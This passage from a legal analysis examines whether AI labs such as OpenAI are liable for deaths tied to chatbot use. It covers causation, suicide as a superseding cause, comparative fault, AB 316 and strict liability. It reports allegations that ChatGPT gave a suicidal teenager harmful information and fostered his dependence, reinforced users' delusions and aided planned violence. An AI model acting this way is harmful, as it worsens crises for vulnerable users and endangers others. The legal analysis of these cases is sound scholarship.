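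The theory also makes causation easier to prove. If OpenAI's own data had already shown the danger, only the last two links remain in doubt, as they do for a lab that knew of the flaw before launch. If the lab did not know but should have looked, the family must still show what proper monitoring would have found. Real chat records can be better evidence of that than a reconstruction of tests nobody ran.

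The Raines already allege most of what they would need. They say OpenAI's data showed a rise in mental health crises, and they allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that a reasonable company would have told users, families and regulators that its safeguards weaken in ordinary conversations. They also allege that a warning would have led Adam's parents to prevent or monitor his use of ChatGPT. That is easier to believe than that Adam would have heeded a warning himself, but his parents would have to show that the warning would have reached them.

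OpenAI's best reply is that monitoring a product is different from monitoring each user. OpenAI can track failure rates across millions of chats without reading individual conversations closely. Stepping in when a particular teenager is in danger raises problems of privacy and false alarms, and the software can miss the danger altogether. By the family's own account, it gave the last image Adam uploaded a self-harm score of zero. The family can answer that the software had already flagged 377 of his messages, so OpenAI did not need to catch the image.

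In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sent conversations about plans to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts and contact the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. Adams's estate should find out whether that system was running before August 5, whether it flagged Soelberg's chats and, if so, what the reviewers did.

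## Deciding whether suicide, violence or misuse breaks the causal link

A family that proves carelessness and cause in fact can still lose on scope of liability, because the last act before the death was a user's suicide or, in Suzanne Adams's case, a killing by her son.

### The risk standard

The clearest modern version of these rules is in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under section 29, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In the standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might have shot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe, even though she would not have been hurt if he had kept the gun.

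Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's act also helped cause the harm. Whether that act was deliberate or came last does not matter by itself. A hotel that leaves its master keys in the lobby cannot put all the blame on the burglar, because preventing burglary is the reason to lock up the keys.

California judges still use the older term "superseding cause" for an independent act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but they often reach the same result. In *Weirum*, the radio contest case, the teenagers' reckless driving did not excuse the station because the risk of such driving was what made the contest careless. California also puts the burden of proof on the defendant, so a company that blames someone's later crime must prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that kind of act.

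In a testing claim, the jury has to know which dangers the skipped tests were meant to catch. Suppose the hypothetical lab finished its tests on distressed users but skipped those on help with weapons, and a user then died by suicide. Another month of weapons testing might have turned up the dangerous conversations by chance, which would satisfy cause in fact. The death would still be outside the scope of liability, because weapons tests are not meant to protect suicidal users.

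| Tests the lab skipped | Death | Within the scope of liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | A user's suicide | No, even if testers would have found the fault by chance |
| Conversations with suicidal users | A user's suicide | Yes, under the risk standard |
| Conversations with suicidal users | A deluded user kills a relative | Arguable |
| All long conversations | Either of these | Probably |

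The third row depends on how broadly jurors describe the risk. The family will describe it as the risk that a chatbot makes a mental crisis worse, which covers both deaths. The lab will describe it as the risk of suicide. The Restatement gives no formula for choosing between these descriptions, and judges usually let the jury choose if reasonable people could disagree.

The first row should worry the families suing OpenAI, because their best evidence of compressed testing concerns the preparedness team's work on catastrophic risks. If they prove only that this team ran short of time, OpenAI can concede this and still argue that none of the deaths resulted from those risks.

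A family has a good argument for liability over a suicide if the lab cut the whole test program. Suppose another week of testing costs $2.5 million and would avert $1.5 million of expected harm from weapons and $1.5 million from suicides. The week is worth its cost only if both harms are counted, so both are among the risks that made it careless to skip the week, and a suicide is within the scope of liability.

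*State Department of State Hospitals v. Superior Court* (2015) may be OpenAI's most useful California precedent on skipped evaluations. The plaintiff alleged that the state had used one expert to evaluate a convicted rapist before his release when the law required two. He murdered her sister four days after he left prison. The California Supreme Court held that the missing evaluation was not a proximate cause of the murder. A second evaluation would have mattered only if both experts had found the man dangerous, a prosecutor had then petitioned to commit him, and a court had agreed. OpenAI can argue that a similar series of decisions lies between a test result and a safer launch. The families can reply that independent officials made the later decisions in the 2015 case, while OpenAI controlled every step from the test to the release.

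### When suicide breaks the link

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger hurt in a train collision became mentally disturbed and killed himself about eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, so the railroad was not liable for it.

Courts have since made exceptions. A defendant can be liable if its wrongful conduct left the person insane or unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. Hospitals and jails can be liable for failing to protect people in their custody who they know are at risk. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court required hospital staff to take reasonable care of a patient admitted after a suicide attempt.

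California's main decision on suicide outside hospitals and jails is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). The family of a man who killed himself alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated him in front of friends and business associates. A state appeals court held that defendants who intend to cause serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide, whether or not the victim was sane. For negligence, it described a rule stricter for plaintiffs, under which suicide breaks the causal link if the victim understood the act and had the power to control it, but not if the defendant's carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse.

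Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted its users to suffer, so the stricter rule threatens the families' claims. OpenAI can use months of chats to argue that Adam Raine understood what he was doing and had time to choose otherwise. His parents would need a psychiatrist to testify that he could no longer control the impulse to kill himself and that ChatGPT had brought him to that state. Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate may find this easier to prove, because it alleges that he was deluded.

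The families can also argue that *Tate*'s rule for negligence should not apply. The defendants in *Tate* allegedly acted on purpose, so the court did not need to decide the rule for careless defendants, and its remarks about it do not bind Judge Schulman. The rule also makes the most sense in a case like *Scheffer*, where the carelessness threatened a different kind of harm. Railroads avoid collisions to prevent injuries, but a lab tests how its model treats suicidal users because one of them might die by suicide. If suicide broke the causal link in every case except those involving an uncontrollable impulse, the lab would have little legal reason to run the test. This is the families' better argument, though no California appeals court has yet ruled on it in a chatbot case.

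Kenneth Nally, who was 24, killed himself in 1979 after receiving counseling from pastors at his church. His parents said the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, even if they can foresee the danger. The court distinguished *Meier* because the hospital there had taken charge of the patient. It also feared that liability would discourage people from offering informal counseling.

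OpenAI can argue that a chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a pastor does, and that liability might lead labs to stop their models from discussing suicide. But *Nally* concerned a failure to help, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son dangerous information and encouraged him to depend on it, which would have left him worse off than if it had said nothing. A manufacturer already owes its product's users a duty of care, so the family does not need the special relationship that was missing in *Nally*. The decision is a much greater obstacle to a claim that OpenAI should have alerted Adam's parents or called for help.

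Other states' laws could change the result. In *Edwards v. Tardif* (1997), a malpractice case, Connecticut's Supreme Court held that a foreseeable suicide does not break the causal link, which could help Soelberg's estate. In Texas, where Zane Shamblin died, a statute makes suicide a defense only if it was the sole cause of the loss. The defense fails if the defendant's breach of a legal standard caused the suicide even in part.

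### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

OpenAI raised several of these issues in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint. According to Bloomberg Law, it wrote that Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that ChatGPT allegedly directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and trusted people. OpenAI also wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT he repeatedly asked people in his life for help and that they ignored him.

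OpenAI then blamed Adam's misuse of the product, which it said caused or contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", as quoted by TechSpot. That wording covers two defenses. OpenAI owes nothing if misuse was the whole cause, and jurors can reduce what it pays if misuse was part of the cause.

His earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's best evidence on cause in fact, because they suggest that he might have died anyway. They are much less useful on scope of liability. California defendants take their victims as they find them, so a company liable for negligence must pay the same damages even if a stronger person would have survived. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts are also the users that self-harm tests are meant to protect.

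The 100 referrals help OpenAI more because they are evidence that its safeguards worked at least some of the time and that Adam had other places to turn. Jurors will need to see what ChatGPT wrote before and after each referral, since a hotline number followed by a harmful answer does little good. If ChatGPT made about 100 referrals, each in response to a different one of the 377 messages that OpenAI's software allegedly flagged, about 277 flagged messages received none.

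The transcripts should settle part of this dispute. OpenAI filed them under seal, but by December 17, 2025, the Raines had chosen to keep only some sealed, so the public may get to read much of the record if the court agrees.

OpenAI's terms of use are a weaker defense. The company argues that the terms required Adam to follow its usage policies, which, according to PC Gamer, prohibited using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". In the terms, OpenAI also told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts. But California lets minors cancel most contracts, and a prohibition deep in the terms is a poor warning. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected a similar argument from Meta in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). A young woman suing over Instagram had never read its terms, but her expert thought warnings should be large and prominent, so Kuhl left the question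 to the jury.

The misuse defense has a similar weakness. Under California's jury instruction for product cases, misuse is a complete defense only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI banned using ChatGPT for self-harm and included self-harm in the red teamers' work before launch, which suggests that it foresaw such use. OpenAI could respond that it foresaw the topic but not a user who kept looking for ways around the safeguards. The strength of that response would depend on how hard Adam had to try to get around them.

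In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act." This is the family's best reply, because it is hard to call a conversation misuse when the design encouraged it. It also makes the case depend much more on the design than on how many weeks OpenAI spent testing it.

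### Deaths at a user's hands

When a user kills someone else, the victim may never have used the product. People generally have no duty to control another adult or to warn that adult's victims. The California Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), requiring therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. A company can also owe a duty when its own conduct made the attack more likely, and this is the Adams estate's best argument.

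The bank that represents the estate will argue that Soelberg acted because of his delusions, and that ChatGPT was partly responsible for them. If the model strengthened his belief that his mother was plotting against him, she was a foreseeable victim. OpenAI will answer that very few deluded people kill anyone, and that its staff could not have predicted in May 2024 that this killing would happen. Under the risk standard, the bank must show that violence by deluded users was one of the dangers that made the testing careless, but not that anyone could have predicted this particular crime. The system card helps the bank a little, because OpenAI listed violence among the subjects its red teamers explored.

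The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six, tests how far this reasoning extends. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee on May 10, 2026. Her claims against the company include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to News4JAX (2026). She is also suing the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, for battery. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder.

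Joshi alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner information useful for an attack and reinforced his beliefs. According to CyberScoop, she also says that the system could recall his earlier conversations, and that hundreds of chats, read together, showed that he might be planning violence at his university. PBS reports that she demands a safeguard that would tell someone when police might need to investigate. These allegations concern the product's safeguards and do not depend on how long OpenAI tested it. To add a testing claim, a lawyer would have to identify a test in which the danger became visible only across many separate chats.

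OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet and had not encouraged anything illegal, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting*. His reply is partly an argument about cause in fact, since a determined attacker could have found the same facts elsewhere. Joshi's point about memory is a good response, because if the attacker had searched public websites instead, no single site would have had the whole pattern.

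Later in 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, disputing that the shooting was foreseeable and that the company had any duty to warn, according to Law360. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Press reports up to early December 2026 show no ruling on the motion.

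Florida precedents support both sides. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a state appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff* and hold a psychiatrist liable for failing to warn a patient's victim. That favors OpenAI, whose relationship with Ikner was far more distant than a psychiatrist's with a patient. But in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover from a store that had sold a gun to her visibly drunk former boyfriend, who then shot her. Joshi can use it to argue that a company is responsible for what it supplies to someone who shows signs of being dangerous. However, the seller in *Kitchen* dealt with the buyer in person, while OpenAI would have had to identify Ikner among hundreds of millions of users.

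The Adams estate has an easier case than Joshi on foreseeability if it can prove its allegations, since Soelberg's delusions focused on a particular person. In a similar, more recent suit, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

### Dividing the fault

An intervening act that does not break the causal link can still reduce the damages. California uses pure comparative fault, under which jurors assign each responsible person a percentage of the fault and reduce a careless victim's damages by the victim's percentage. The rule applies to strict product liability as well as negligence. In a wrongful-death claim, each relative's damages fall by the dead person's share of the fault and by that relative's own share.

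Suppose the family of the hypothetical user lost $500,000 in financial support and $4.5 million in companionship. Jurors assign 40 percent of the fault to the lab, 30 percent to the user, and 30 percent to a clinic that the family did not sue. The lab owes 70 percent of the economic loss ($350,000), because California makes it cover the clinic's share, but only 40 percent of the noneconomic loss ($1.8 million), for a total of $2.15 million. If jurors instead assigned 10 percent to the lab and 60 percent to the user, the lab would owe $650,000. So even a lab that expects to lose on superseding cause has good reason to present the same evidence.

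OpenAI's statement that people ignored Adam's cries for help could support such a division of fault. The company could ask jurors to assign fault to people who are not defendants, and to his parents if they were careless. The law allows this, but it is risky because jurors may dislike a company that blames grieving parents when its own software was flagging their son's messages.

The family can argue that a suicidal teenager should bear little or no fault. California courts compare a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, knowledge and experience. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court went further and refused to reduce the damages of a suicidal patient whose caregivers had a duty to prevent her from harming herself. A California court need not follow that decision, and OpenAI would deny having any such duty. But the reasoning matches the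 families' argument under the risk standard, since OpenAI would be seeking to reduce damages because of the act that careful testing was supposed to prevent.

Where a suit is filed matters more when the user killed someone else. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a California bar's parking lot. Jurors put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker, 20 percent on the bar and 5 percent on the customer, and the appeals court limited the bar's noneconomic damages to its 20 percent share. OpenAI could seek the same limit by arguing that Soelberg bears most of the fault for Adams's death. Florida generally does not let a negligent defendant reduce its share this way. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), its Supreme Court refused to let a store compare its negligence with a gunman's intentional crime. Joshi may therefore recover more than the Adams estate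 if she wins, though her duty argument may be harder.

### The defense that the AI acted on its own

A lab might also argue that its model was the intervening actor, saying that nobody programmed the chatbot to encourage suicide and that the system learned to do so by itself. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

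AB 316 leaves defenses other than the AI's autonomy available, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI blames Adam's use of ChatGPT and his earlier condition, not the AI's autonomy, so AB 316 would change little there, even if it applies to a death before it took effect.

The law matters more when a company says it could not have foreseen what its model would do. The law still permits that argument, though in practice it can sound much like the prohibited one. A judge may have to stop a lab's lawyer from saying "the model did it" while allowing an engineer to testify that nobody expected the behavior. In a testing case, the family can add that the lab didn't expect the behavior because it skipped the test.

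*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that AB 316 does not determine how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design. Yao would use the record of the interaction to find where the conversation departed from what the user had authorized. If a companion chatbot shifts toward encouraging self-harm without instruction from the user, this approach places responsibility on the developer's side. If the user steers every step, the ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. Chat logs are well suited to this analysis, but the approach works less well when a suicidal user asks for harmful help, because the request may itself be a symptom, and a careful product should not simply follow it.

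### What the first social media jury did

A Los Angeles trial against Meta and Google provides the best evidence of how California jurors handle harm with several causes. A 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, or K.G.M., alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. Her case was the first of the test cases before Judge Kuhl.

The companies had tried to end the case before trial by disputing causation, but Kuhl refused in November 2025. Kaley had testified that features such as autoplay contributed to her addiction, and an expert was ready to testify that such features can cause this kind of harm. Google called the causation issues "undeniably complex", and Kuhl agreed but left them to the jury. Kaley's mother had also testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known the dangers, which was enough to send the warning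 claim to trial.

During the five-week trial, the defense stressed medical records describing emotional and physical abuse at home, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in the plaintiff's harm, not whether the apps had hurt her more than the abuse had. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, explained the phrase by saying that a cupcake contains very little baking soda but would not rise without it, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

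On March 25, 2026, the jury found that both companies were negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. The causation questions in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube were narrow. Jurors answered yes when asked whether the company's negligence, and then its failure to warn, was a substantial factor in causing harm. They did not have to rank the causes or assign a share of fault to the plaintiff's family. The vote was ten to two on every question, according to Good Morning America, and nine votes would have been enough.

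MLex reported that the jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube, and the same amounts again in punitive damages. The companies' shares cover the whole compensatory award, even though jurors had heard at length about Kaley's home life. The jurors may have already excluded harm from other causes when they set the total, which would explain why it was modest for years of mental illness.

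The verdict is encouraging for the OpenAI families because it shows that jurors who know a young person was already in trouble can still hold a product responsible for making things worse. It helps less with the harder questions. Kaley survived, so the jury did not have to decide whether a suicide breaks the causal link. Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps and did not have to prove what a longer test would have found. Kuhl also told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos Kaley saw, because of Section 230. Jurors in the Raine case will have to read what ChatGPT wrote, which could make the harm more vivid but also lets OpenAI point to its 100 referrals.

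In April 2026, Kuhl refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes, including sexual assault, from later social media cases, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). OpenAI can therefore expect to present its evidence about users' lives, and families who sue over a suicide can expect jurors to hear about earlier attempts, family conflict and medical treatment.

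Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial on June 9, 2026. She found "substantial evidence" that design features had harmed Kaley and noted that the jury had received repeated instructions not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Unlike the jury's verdict, an appellate ruling on causation would bind Judge Schulman.

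The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict. Meta settled during jury selection on October 30, and Snap settled on November 2, two days before opening statements, according to *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (Kitson, 2026).

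## Adding liability for the activity of releasing models

Under the negligence rules, the hypothetical lab can release as many models as it likes, as long as it tests each one for four weeks. If a carefully tested model contributes to a death, the family has no negligence claim, though they could still sue over a defective product if they could prove a defect. A broader rule would make a lab pay for the deaths its releases cause even if it was careful and the model had no defect. No court is known to have applied such a rule to an AI company.

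### Care and activity

A company's care level is how carefully it does something each time, and its activity level is whether, how often and how widely it does it. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell argued that negligence usually controls only care, while strict liability controls both.

His main example is driving. Careful drivers still hit pedestrians sometimes, but under negligence they don't have to pay for those accidents. So they decide how much to drive by considering only their own benefit, even though every mile puts pedestrians at risk. Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause. They still have a reason to drive carefully, and they also skip trips worth less to them than the harm they expect to cause.

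The argument for strict liability is weaker when the victims are customers. If diners knew the true risk of food poisoning, they would eat out less, and a negligence rule would work well enough. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too much, and strict liability corrects this by raising the price of a meal. People who open a chatbot for help with homework probably underestimate the risk that it will worsen a mental crisis. But Shavell noted that strict liability makes customers' mistakes harmless only if money can compensate them. Damages cannot compensate a person who has died, so a lab would still need to warn its users. Suzanne Adams was in the pedestrian's position, since the danger to her came from her son's conversations with a chatbot.

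A rushed release involves choices about both care and activity. Cutting testing from 12 weeks to one lowers the level of care. Releasing four models a year instead of two, opening a model to everyone at once, or releasing it at all raises the level of activity. The Raines' allegation that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch from later in 2024 to May 13 covers both, because an earlier launch meant less testing and more months of public use. The extra months alone probably don't explain Adam's death, since he died in April 2025 and a launch later in 2024 would still have come before that.

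The line between care and activity depends partly on what courts are willing to examine. If a judge lets jurors decide whether a careful lab would have released a model to a small group of adults first, the breadth of the release becomes a question of care. Judges rarely let jurors decide whether a company should have made a product at all, because jurors would have to estimate its value to everyone who used it. The California Supreme Court showed the same reluctance in *Gilead*, the HIV drug case. Strict liability avoids this problem by letting the lab decide whether to release a model and making it pay for any resulting harm.

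### How many models the hypothetical lab should release

Without testing, the hypothetical model's expected harm is $60 million (0.5 × $120 million). Four weeks of testing reduce that by about $15 million, so a carefully tested release still has an expected harm of about $45 million. Suppose the lab could make four releases a year, each with the same risk, and that the first would earn the most. The earnings below are net of all costs, including the cost of the four-week delay.

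| Release | Lab's earnings | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100m | $45.4m | $54.6m |
| Second | $70m | $45.4m | $24.6m |
| Third | $40m | $45.4m | −$5.4m |
| Fourth | $10m | $45.4m | −$35.4m |

A lab liable only for negligence makes all four releases, because it tested carefully and owes nothing for the remaining harm. The net benefit is about $38 million. A strictly liable lab expects to pay $45.4 million in damages per release, so it stops after two, and the net benefit rises to about $79 million.

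In this example, the number of releases matters more than the length of the tests. Testing all four models for four weeks instead of one gains about $10 million in total, while dropping the last two releases gains about $41 million. Strict liability would also lead the lab to choose four weeks of testing on its own, since the three extra weeks cost less than the damages they avoid. No jury would have to decide how long a reasonable lab tests, so hindsight could not distort that decision.

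The labs' best economic objection is that they cannot charge for all the benefit their models provide. Suppose each release gives users another $20 million of benefit that the lab can't charge for. The third release is now worth making, because its total benefit of $60 million exceeds the harm. A strictly liable lab still doesn't make it, because the $40 million it would earn is less than the harm it would have to pay for.

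| Releases in the year | Net benefit without the extra gain to users | Net benefit with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two (strict liability) | $79m | $119m |
| Three | $74m | $134m |
| Four (negligence only) | $38m | $118m |

With the extra gain included, strict liability beats negligence by less than $1 million. If users gained just over $20.4 million per release, negligence would be the better rule, even though it leads to one release too many. The case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on how much users gain from each release, which nobody has measured for chatbots. Free access strengthens the objection, because a lab gets no subscription fee from free users who benefit.

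The lab's decisions also depend on how much of the harm it actually pays for. Many bereaved families never sue, and in California a user's share of the fault reduces even strict-liability damages. If the lab pays for less than 88 percent of the harm it causes, it makes the third release, and below 22 percent it makes all four. The lab could also pay too much. If each user would have had a 70 percent chance of surviving without the model, every family could prove causation, and the lab would pay in full for the 30 percent who would have died anyway. Its expected bill would rise to about $65 million per release, and the second release would barely be worth making. Shavell's model leaves out these difficulties because it does not include litigation costs or limits on the scope of liability.

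The example also treats every release as a new source of harm, but some releases fix old faults. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly improved the model's score on mental health emergencies. A lab that feared liability for each release might keep a worse model in service. A court could reduce that risk by defining the activity as offering a model to the public, so that continuing to offer an old model also counts.

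### The no-release comparison

A claim based on the activity of releasing the model also changes what the family must prove about causation. Jurors decide whether the death would have happened without the release, rather than whether longer testing would have prevented it.

This liability leaves the family only one of the four causal links to prove, that the person would have survived. On the hypothetical figures, that link has a probability of 0.7, so the family wins. It would lose a claim based on shortened testing, where the probability is 0.20 with three more weeks of testing and 0.42 with 11. But the 0.7 is the chance of survival for a person talking to a safer model. An expert would need to estimate the chance separately for a person with no chatbot, who would have missed its helpful replies as well as its harmful ones.

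The lab's best response is that the person would have used something else. If there was a 20 percent chance that he would have turned to a rival's model that was just as dangerous for him, the probability that he would have survived falls from 0.7 to 0.56 (0.7 × 0.8). At 30 percent it falls to 0.49, and the family loses. The families' allegation about the race with Google helps OpenAI because it suggests that a competing model was almost ready. An older version of ChatGPT was also available.

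An expert could test this by running the user's conversations on the older version and on the rival's model from that time. If those models gave far fewer harmful replies, they were poor substitutes for the one that contributed to the death.

The family can also argue that it is legally irrelevant whether the person would otherwise have used another lab's model. Someone who shoots a man about to drink poisoned tea has still killed him, even if the tea would have killed him minutes later. The lab will answer that the bullet clearly caused the death, whereas jurors can judge a chatbot's effect only by imagining what would have happened without it. The family has the better policy argument, because if each lab could avoid liability by pointing to other labs' dangerous models, nobody would be responsible.

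### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. They call these activities abnormally dangerous or, in California, ultrahazardous. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator fumigated a commercial building with hydrocyanic acid gas, which poisoned a pharmacy worker. The California Supreme Court held the exterminator liable without proof of carelessness. The judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

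California courts use the six factors in section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1977. They weigh the factors together, so a plaintiff doesn't have to win on all six.

| Factor | The families' argument | The labs' argument |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | One fault can reach millions of people | The risk to each user is tiny |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | People have died | Almost all conversations end without harm |
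| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Some faults appear only after months of public use | Better tests and safeguards can control it |
| Not a matter of common usage | Few companies release frontier models | Hundreds of millions of people use them |
| Inappropriate to the place | Labs offer the models to minors at home | Location means little for software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | A safer design could offer the same benefits | The models help people study, work and find support |

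The first factor depends heavily on whether a judge counts total expected harm or expected harm per user. The hypothetical release carries $45 million of expected harm, which sounds like a serious danger, but that is 45 cents for each of its 100 million users.

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. "Everyone" includes users and other people outside the lab, so a lab can argue that a danger does not count if ordinary parental supervision would remove it.

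The hardest requirement for the families may be showing that the activity is not in common usage. They will describe the activity as building and releasing frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. But the commentary to section 20 treats the supply of electricity and gas as common even where a single company provides it, because the wires and pipes are everywhere. Chatbots look similar because they are widely used, even though few companies release them.

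Some scholars think courts should abandon the requirement that an activity be uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, agrees that strict liability should apply only to dangerous activities, but sees no good reason to exempt those that many people engage in. If the purpose is to make people consider the harm that remains after they take care, strict liability may matter more for a common activity than for a rare one, because the common activity causes more harm in total. Even if this argument persuaded Judge Schulman, the court would still have to weigh common usage because California precedent includes it.

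*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) is the most useful case for the labs. In January 1979, a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes, and the railroad that ran the yard had to pay $981,022.75 for decontamination. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical, and won in the trial court on a strict liability claim.

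Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, reversed. He accepted Shavell's reasoning that strict liability gives a company a reason to relocate, change or reduce an activity. But he concluded that negligence law could deal with the danger in this case, because the leak had apparently happened when someone failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, not because the chemical ate through the tank. He also saw no obvious way to reduce the activity, since the rail network runs through cities and a detour might have caused more accidents. He sent the case back for the trial court to consider negligence.

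OpenAI can make the same argument about compressed testing. If the company could have prevented the deaths by testing properly, the law needs only to punish careless testing. A California appeals court reasoned similarly in *Edwards v. Post Transportation Co.* (1991), where a driver delivered sulfuric acid into the wrong tank. The court held that the activity was not ultrahazardous because careful handling would have avoided the danger.

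The families can answer that, in the hypothetical figures, reasonable testing averts only about a quarter of the expected harm, so most of the danger remains even if every lab is careful. A lab can also reduce its activity more easily than a chemical company can move a railway, by releasing fewer models or limiting who may use them.

OpenAI could also cite cases about guns in its defense. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court applying Louisiana law refused to treat handgun sales as ultrahazardous, because the injuries came from what other people did with the guns. But a gun maker loses control of its product at the sale, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems during every conversation. The families should therefore define the activity as operating the model for the public, not only launching it.

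Even if a judge accepted that definition, a plaintiff would face two further limits on strict liability. One, a version of the risk standard, requires the harm to be of the kind that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm, and the mothers killed their young. Washington's Supreme Court denied strict liability because the risks that make blasting abnormally dangerous are debris and vibration. If a judge classed frontier AI as abnormally dangerous because it might help someone build a weapon, a user's suicide would fall outside the rule for the same reason.

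The other limit is section 24 of the Third Restatement, which denies this strict liability to people who were hurt while seeking a benefit from the activity. A vet bitten while treating a dangerous animal, for example, has to prove negligence. Adam Raine and most of the others who died were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. A California judge would not have to follow section 24, but OpenAI would cite it. Suzanne Adams's estate can avoid this limit if she sought no benefit from her son's conversations. Her estate therefore has the best chance of using this doctrine, although it must still prove that violence by deluded users is one of the risks that make releasing models abnormally dangerous.

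### Weil's proposal and its critics

Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor at Touro Law according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is the best-known advocate of applying these rules to AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. A tiger's owner must pay if it bites off a neighbor's hand, however carefully he kept the animal.

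According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, courts could treat the training and deployment of "unpredictable and uncontrollable" systems as abnormally dangerous if they are persuaded of the danger. This covers more than releases, because a system might cause harm while the lab is still training it.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Ordinary damages would leave that risk out of a lab's calculations, so he proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases to make up the difference.

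Suppose a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, but the lab would go bankrupt long before it paid the full damages. If the same flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller accident instead, punitive damages of $1 billion for that accident would add the missing $10 million to the lab's expected liability. To work properly, such damages would have to apply to careful labs too. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the legislature would probably have to change the law.

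A chatbot suicide case is poorly suited to this treatment. A model that flatters a desperate teenager may be very dangerous to him, but that is little evidence that it could launch a cyberattack. A court would need evidence linking his death to the risk of a global disaster before making the lab pay for that risk in his family's suit.

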